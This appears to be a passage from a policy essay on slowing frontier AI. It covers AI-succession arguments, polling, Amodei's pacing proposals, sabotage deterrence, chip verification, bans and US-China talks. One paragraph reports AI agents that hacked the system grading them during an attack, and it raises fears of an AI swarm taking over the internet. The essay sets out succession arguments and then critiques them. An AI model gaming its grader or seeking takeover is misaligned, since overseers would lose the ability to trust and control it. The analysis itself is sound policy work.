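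*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gives one version of this view. It starts from a theory in physics that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture energy and use it up. The notes treat life, intelligence and capitalism as examples, and propose to follow this "will of the universe" by helping civilisation grow. They hold that it doesn't matter what thinking beings are made of. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth, and point out that people would never have evolved if earlier species had been able to prevent their own successors. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who uses the pseudonym Beff Jezos, is among the followers who call themselves post-humanists and think intelligence must move out of biological bodies to reach the stars.

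The idea is older than e/acc. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it.

People often confuse support for AI successors with the safety argument because both favour many AI systems and few restrictions. But evidence that people will lose control counts heavily against Zuckerberg's promise that they will direct most of the world's intelligence. Someone who wants AI successors can accept the same evidence calmly, or even regard the end of human control as progress. An advocate of rapid development who says that AI will turn out well may therefore mean that it will be good for people, or that it will be good for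 their AI successors.

Serious ethical arguments support succession. If a machine can enjoy its life or suffer, it is hard to see why its experiences should count for less because it is made of silicon. A civilisation of such minds might be far larger and happier than ours, and could survive on planets where people can't. Parents accept that their descendants will have different values and will eventually run the world without them. And if AI systems are conscious, keeping them permanently under human orders looks a lot like slavery.

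The most obvious doubt is whether the successors would feel anything. People might hand the world to machines with no experiences, and then even the richest civilisation in history would be worth nothing to anybody. The notes dismiss such "zombie" intelligence, arguing that conscious systems would have an evolutionary advantage. But nobody has shown that consciousness makes a machine more efficient. Competition could just as well favour machines that feel nothing, or ones that work hard because they suffer.

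The appeal to physics is weaker still. Even if the universe tends in some direction, people have no duty to help it along. One reader of the notes imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will support younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that is no reason to let her die.

Equal moral worth also doesn't give anyone a right to replace somebody else. A newborn matters as much as its grandparents, but its parents may not kill the grandparents to make room for it. An advocate of succession could reply that nobody has to die, and that people might retire in comfort while AI systems ran things. That is much easier to defend, but it still requires the AI systems to keep treating people well after people have lost the power to insist on it, and it requires the people now alive to agree.

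The notes' preference for competition over central control leaves little room for such an agreement. A footnote suggests an archipelago of online states, each with its own rules, and people could choose among them. Being able to leave helps protect people from a bad local government, but not from an AI that threatens the whole planet.

People who keep control for now can still decide later to share the world with AI minds, but they may never regain control once they give it up. Given how little anyone knows about machine consciousness, that seems to matter more than the successionist concern that waiting postpones lives that might be very good.

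### What Americans want

If successors require consent, they seem unlikely to get it soon from Americans, most of whom want AI to develop more slowly and stay under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC conducted between 24 and 28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

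Other polls had similar results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported more regulation. A Public First poll for Politico asked people to weigh safety against American leadership. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported the poll's results in Chinese, so the original wording may have differed slightly.

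| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Labow) | Speed of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Navigator Research | Regulation of AI | More 66%, less 12% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards for AI companies, "even if it slows down AI development" | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | What American AI companies should do | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
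| Public First | Pausing work on more advanced AI | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| Public First | Safety against leadership | Accept falling behind other countries 43%, take risks to lead 37% |

Public support for slowing AI development depends on which drawbacks a poll question includes. Nearly everyone favours safety standards that might slow AI down, but the public is almost evenly split when slowing down means falling behind other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarises the network's September poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

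People also want human control over everyday uses of AI. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. Many would let AI do medical and administrative tasks if a person reviewed the work, but 60% were uncomfortable with its use for things like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable.

Zuckerberg could also find some support in these polls. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A majority shares his view that the people behind AI are the greater danger, though not necessarily his remedy.

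The polls are less encouraging about who could make a decision that people would accept. In the same survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than favored either party. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate AI. Such experts could inspect and advise, but only a government can make their conclusions binding on a company that disagrees.

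## Slowing down without handing over the lead

Americans are divided over whether to accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety. Several proposals for restraint try to avoid that choice, either by slowing down while keeping the American lead or by stopping a rival from exploiting a lead of its own. If none of them would work, the case for racing is much stronger.

### Amodei's change of mind

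When thousands of people called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. Studying the dangers of AI agents with the models of that period was, he says, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he wanted companies to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. Since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was doing more of the work to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Current models are advanced enough to show researchers what goes wrong, so he thinks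 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements might be illegal.
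3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

So far, the only binding commitment is Anthropic's to admit evaluators, and Anthropic could withdraw it, as it withdrew its promise to pause. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord on internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

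On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would bind every company at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarises it in *AI* (2026), the law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block training as well as release. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and a new model would have to wait before it could help build the next one. Companies couldn't train or deploy more capable models without matching improvements in safety. States could pass stricter laws in most areas.

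Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the September essay within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, disagreed, and Parekh writes that Washington then "called it a hoax". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and Brockman have since proposed their own limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. This is a change for Brockman, who in 2016 expected many equally capable agents to keep one another in check.

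### What a waiting period would cost

Amodei suggests that the legal waiting period should start at 60 to 90 days and that a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. During those 14 days, its safety and security staff may use a new frontier model, but nobody may use it for research that would make future models more capable.

A company can carry on with its older models while it waits, so it loses less than the full period. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one, a wait of T days costs

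T × (1 − 1/k)

days of progress.

| Speed of research with the new model | Progress lost in a 14-day wait | Progress lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 72 days |

The wait slows research only a little while each new model adds little to it, and slows it more as self-improvement speeds up. A brake should work this way, but 14 days is a very weak one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that people have six more generations of models before they lose control. Six 14-day waits would postpone that loss of control by 84 days only if research stopped during them. If research continued and each new model doubled its speed, the delay would be 42 days.

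Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. People who worry about AI disagree among themselves about this. Scott Alexander has argued against a company stopping alone to raise awareness, and Buterin and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz have replied to him. If the leading company stopped and nobody followed, the second company would reach the same point a few months later. The case for stopping alone therefore depends mostly on whether it would persuade other companies or the government to act. Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

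Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next generation of models from November until at least January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company wants the time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, and that it says no incident prompted the delay. A six-week delay is about a fifth of the average American lead over China. The postponement is the best evidence yet that a company will accept an expensive delay without an accident forcing it to, although it followed a summer of accidents. Investors seem not to have minded, since Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading.

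Critics mostly object to who would be in charge. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good criticism of the voluntary version, and Amodei's proposed law would partly address it.

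Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". If Congress set the waiting period, companies could obey it without an agreement with one another. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes taking the decision away from companies and national governments and giving it to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity. People might well accept the assembly's decision, but governments would still have to enforce it.

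A joint slowdown by democracies is better than racing if it binds all their leading companies and the total delay stays shorter than their lead over everyone else. If the democracies delayed each generation of AI by 45 days and China didn't slow down at all, a seven-month lead would last four generations. Researchers would have to make good use of that time, because the democracies would have used up their lead to get it.

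### What 1,171 employees asked for

Two months before publishing his essay, Amodei and 1,170 other employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The other signatories include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic. Zhao signed although Zuckerberg opposes even a month's delay.

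The statement's signatories ask the American government to support international work on the technical tools and forms of oversight needed "to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI automates its own development. They say that society "may need the option to buy time", and that the world currently has no such tools. People often describe the statement as a call to slow down, but it contains no speed limit, deadline or condition for slowing down, and the signatories promise nothing on behalf of their employers.

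This modesty probably explains why so many senior people signed. Even someone who favours racing could sign, since the option to slow down has few drawbacks until somebody uses it. The statement may also help companies caught in a trust dilemma, by showing each of them that people at the others also want to be able to slow down. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing, saying that the statement helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

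### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) that countries could restrain one another without agreeing to slow down. If a country seemed close to a decisive advantage, its rivals would sabotage its project. Each country would expect this and so wouldn't try to gain one. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations among the great powers.

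A rival might start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then hack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want countries to make these stages clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to grow into a general war.

This idea is attractive because it doesn't require the rivals to trust each other or have equally advanced AI. China could deter the United States while seven months behind, because wrecking an advanced project is easier than building an equally advanced one.

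But a country that threatens nuclear retaliation can wait until somebody attacks it, and an attack is hard to miss. A country that threatens sabotage has to notice a rival's project and act before it succeeds, and satellite images can reveal a data centre but not a better training method. The country also has to decide what justifies sabotage. Amodei describes self-improvement as "a broad spectrum of activities", from making chips run slightly more efficiently to building a successor without human help, and a rival could move along that spectrum without ever doing anything that looked like a provocation.

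The threat must also be severe enough to matter. Suppose a country would gain G by completing its project and lose L if a rival sabotaged it. Sabotage deters it only if the chance of success is greater than

G/(G + L)

If the country would lose only a data centre worth a tenth of what it hopes to gain, its rival has to succeed more than 91% of the time to deter it. A harsher punishment would lower that figure, but the threat would be less believable because few leaders would lightly bomb a nuclear-armed country. Supporters of the policy can reply that a government facing permanent domination might take that risk. That is possible, but it also means the policy could end in war.

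Sabotage may not achieve much either. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges by 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. An AI company can store copies of a model far more easily than Iran could store spare centrifuges.

Deterrence by sabotage is better than racing if each side can spot a dangerous project early and disrupt it repeatedly without starting a war. Even then, it only gains time, and neither side learns how to control what it is building.

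### Counting chips

Governments would have less reason to threaten sabotage if they could inspect one another's projects. Inspectors can only verify a limit on something they can count, and the best candidate is computing power. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and the electricity used by a large number of chips is hard to hide. Countries could register their chips and agree on a maximum number of operations for training any one model.

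In a 2023 paper, "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?", the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might check whether a company's training runs were permitted. Each chip would occasionally record a trace of the model it was working on. Inspectors would choose chips at random, and the company would have to show records of a permitted training run that explained the traces. They could then repeat small parts of that run to confirm that the records were genuine.

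They wouldn't need to examine many chips. If a forbidden run uses a fraction f of the registered chips and inspectors check k of them, the chance that they pick at least one chip from the forbidden run is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a training run uses 1% of a country's chips, checking 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run, however many chips the country owns. It is harder to tell what a chip is doing when companies train models on the output of other models, because producing training data looks much like serving customers.

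Unregistered chips are a bigger problem. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a weapons programme elsewhere. The amount of warning the world would get depends on how many chips a cheat could hide. The table is based on a limit of 10^27 operations and chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and need 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. These chip figures are roughly right for the Nvidia H100, which dates from 2022; newer chips are faster.

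| Hidden chips | Electricity needed | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | About 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | About 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 megawatts | About 4 weeks |

A small secret site would therefore be too slow to matter, while a site with a million chips would use as much power as a large city. The difficult case is a mid-sized site, such as one with 100,000 chips. Inspectors might find it through satellite images of cooling equipment, electricity records, gaps in chip makers' sales figures, or an employee who talks. If they found it after six months, other countries would have about three and a half months to respond.

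That warning time would shrink as training methods improved. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given capability each year, then after two years the 100,000 chips would need only about ten weeks to reach that capability. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research into more efficient training, which is much harder to inspect.

Rivals could send inspectors to each other, or they could rely on an international body. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This is a better precedent for Amodei's embedded evaluators than banking, because the two sides deeply distrusted each other. The essay *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues instead for a United Nations process in which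 the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards. Under its proposal, a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition would have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. That might look fairer to the rest of the world, but Washington and Beijing would have to let the body overrule them.

Companies and governments would also fear that inspectors might steal their secrets. Shavit's method reduces this risk because inspectors mostly see traces and records, but they would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips.

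A verified limit is better than racing if inspectors would catch cheating early enough for other countries to respond before the cheater gained a decisive advantage. It seems the most promising of these alternatives if countries can build the verification system in time. As the employees acknowledge in their statement, countries haven't built it yet.

### Outlawing superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The main objection in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) is that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists.

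The objection raises a real difficulty, because a developer may find out that a system is superintelligent only after building it. A ban on superintelligence alone would then come too late. Legislators have to ban systems that show warning signs, and any list of signs broad enough to catch dangerous systems early will probably also cover some that are useful and fairly safe. Drunk-driving laws have the same flaw. Most drivers over the limit would get home safely, but a law that banned only crashing would be a poor substitute. How broad the list should be depends on how bad a loss of control would be, and people who think such a loss is unlikely will find almost any list too broad.

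According to the same article, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress. Such a ban would not affect existing products, but legislators would have to decide how much help from AI is too much, since AI already writes much of the code at AI companies. Amodei proposes his waiting period as a way to set that limit.

A ban is easier for voters to understand than a licensing system, and no domestic competitor gains by ignoring it. It doesn't bind foreigners, though countries sometimes adopt similar bans without a treaty. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had produced the first gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. But the punishment came after the babies were born, and no army thought it needed the technology to win a war.

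A ban in one country is better than racing if other leading countries pass and enforce similar bans. Even without similar bans elsewhere, it could be better if the danger of losing control is great enough to justify a one-sided delay. Someone who puts that danger at 50% may accept this argument, but someone who puts it at 5% and fears a Chinese victory will not.

### What Washington and Beijing have written down

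Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Each government published its own account of the September agreement. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

| | White House | Xinhua |
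|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergency contact | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Nothing on this |

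The difference in names matters less than it seems, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. The two governments' omissions matter more. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each country would have to tell the other. Neither account of the dialogue limits what anyone may build or provides for inspections. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

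In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep it under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Like the furniture company's managers who were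 involved in setting prices, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target can be "involved" in the decision but have little control over it.

By comparison, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, the White House recorded the agreement in its written account. The 2026 talks are useful mainly because they give officials someone to call, and a call could prevent one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other. But a phone line doesn't slow AI development in either country. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

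### Cheats and outsiders

All these plans could fail if a country that cheats, or never joins, overtakes those that hold back. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no routine inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Aschenbrenner's warning that a few months of cheating could be decisive is most convincing when an agreement's verification is no better than that convention's.

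A lead gives the restrained country some protection. Suppose a country is L months ahead when everyone stops. A cheat then works in secret for d months at a fraction g of normal speed, and once the others notice they need r months to restart. Their remaining lead is

L − gd − r

With a lead of seven months and one month to restart, the results are:

| Time before anyone notices | Cheat works at full speed | Cheat works at half speed |
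|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months ahead | 4.5 months ahead |
| 6 months | Level | 3 months ahead |
| 12 months | 6 months behind | Level |

A secret project would probably be slower than an open one, since it would have fewer chips and couldn't recruit freely. Inspections could therefore be good enough even if they took six months to find it. But if the project's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, the secret work could go faster than normal, and six months might be too long. An agreement would be much safer if countries made it before that became possible.

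Countries that refuse to join would need advanced chips, and the countries that make those chips and the chipmaking machines could refuse to sell. Slowing the leader would also slow rivals that copy its models through distillation, but Chinese companies would be more likely to catch up or move ahead if they depended less on distillation. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement with China.

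A plan that slows AI development while preserving America's lead would require China to accept second place. A government that believes falling even slightly behind makes it hard to catch up has little reason to sign. American officials would presumably refuse a deal that froze them seven months behind. China might still accept if it feared a loss of control over AI, or a decisive American advantage, more than it minded being second. It would also gain inspections of American laboratories and perhaps a share of the benefits. The United States could offer to relax its chip controls as inspections proved reliable, but that would mean giving up part of its lead in exchange for more safety.
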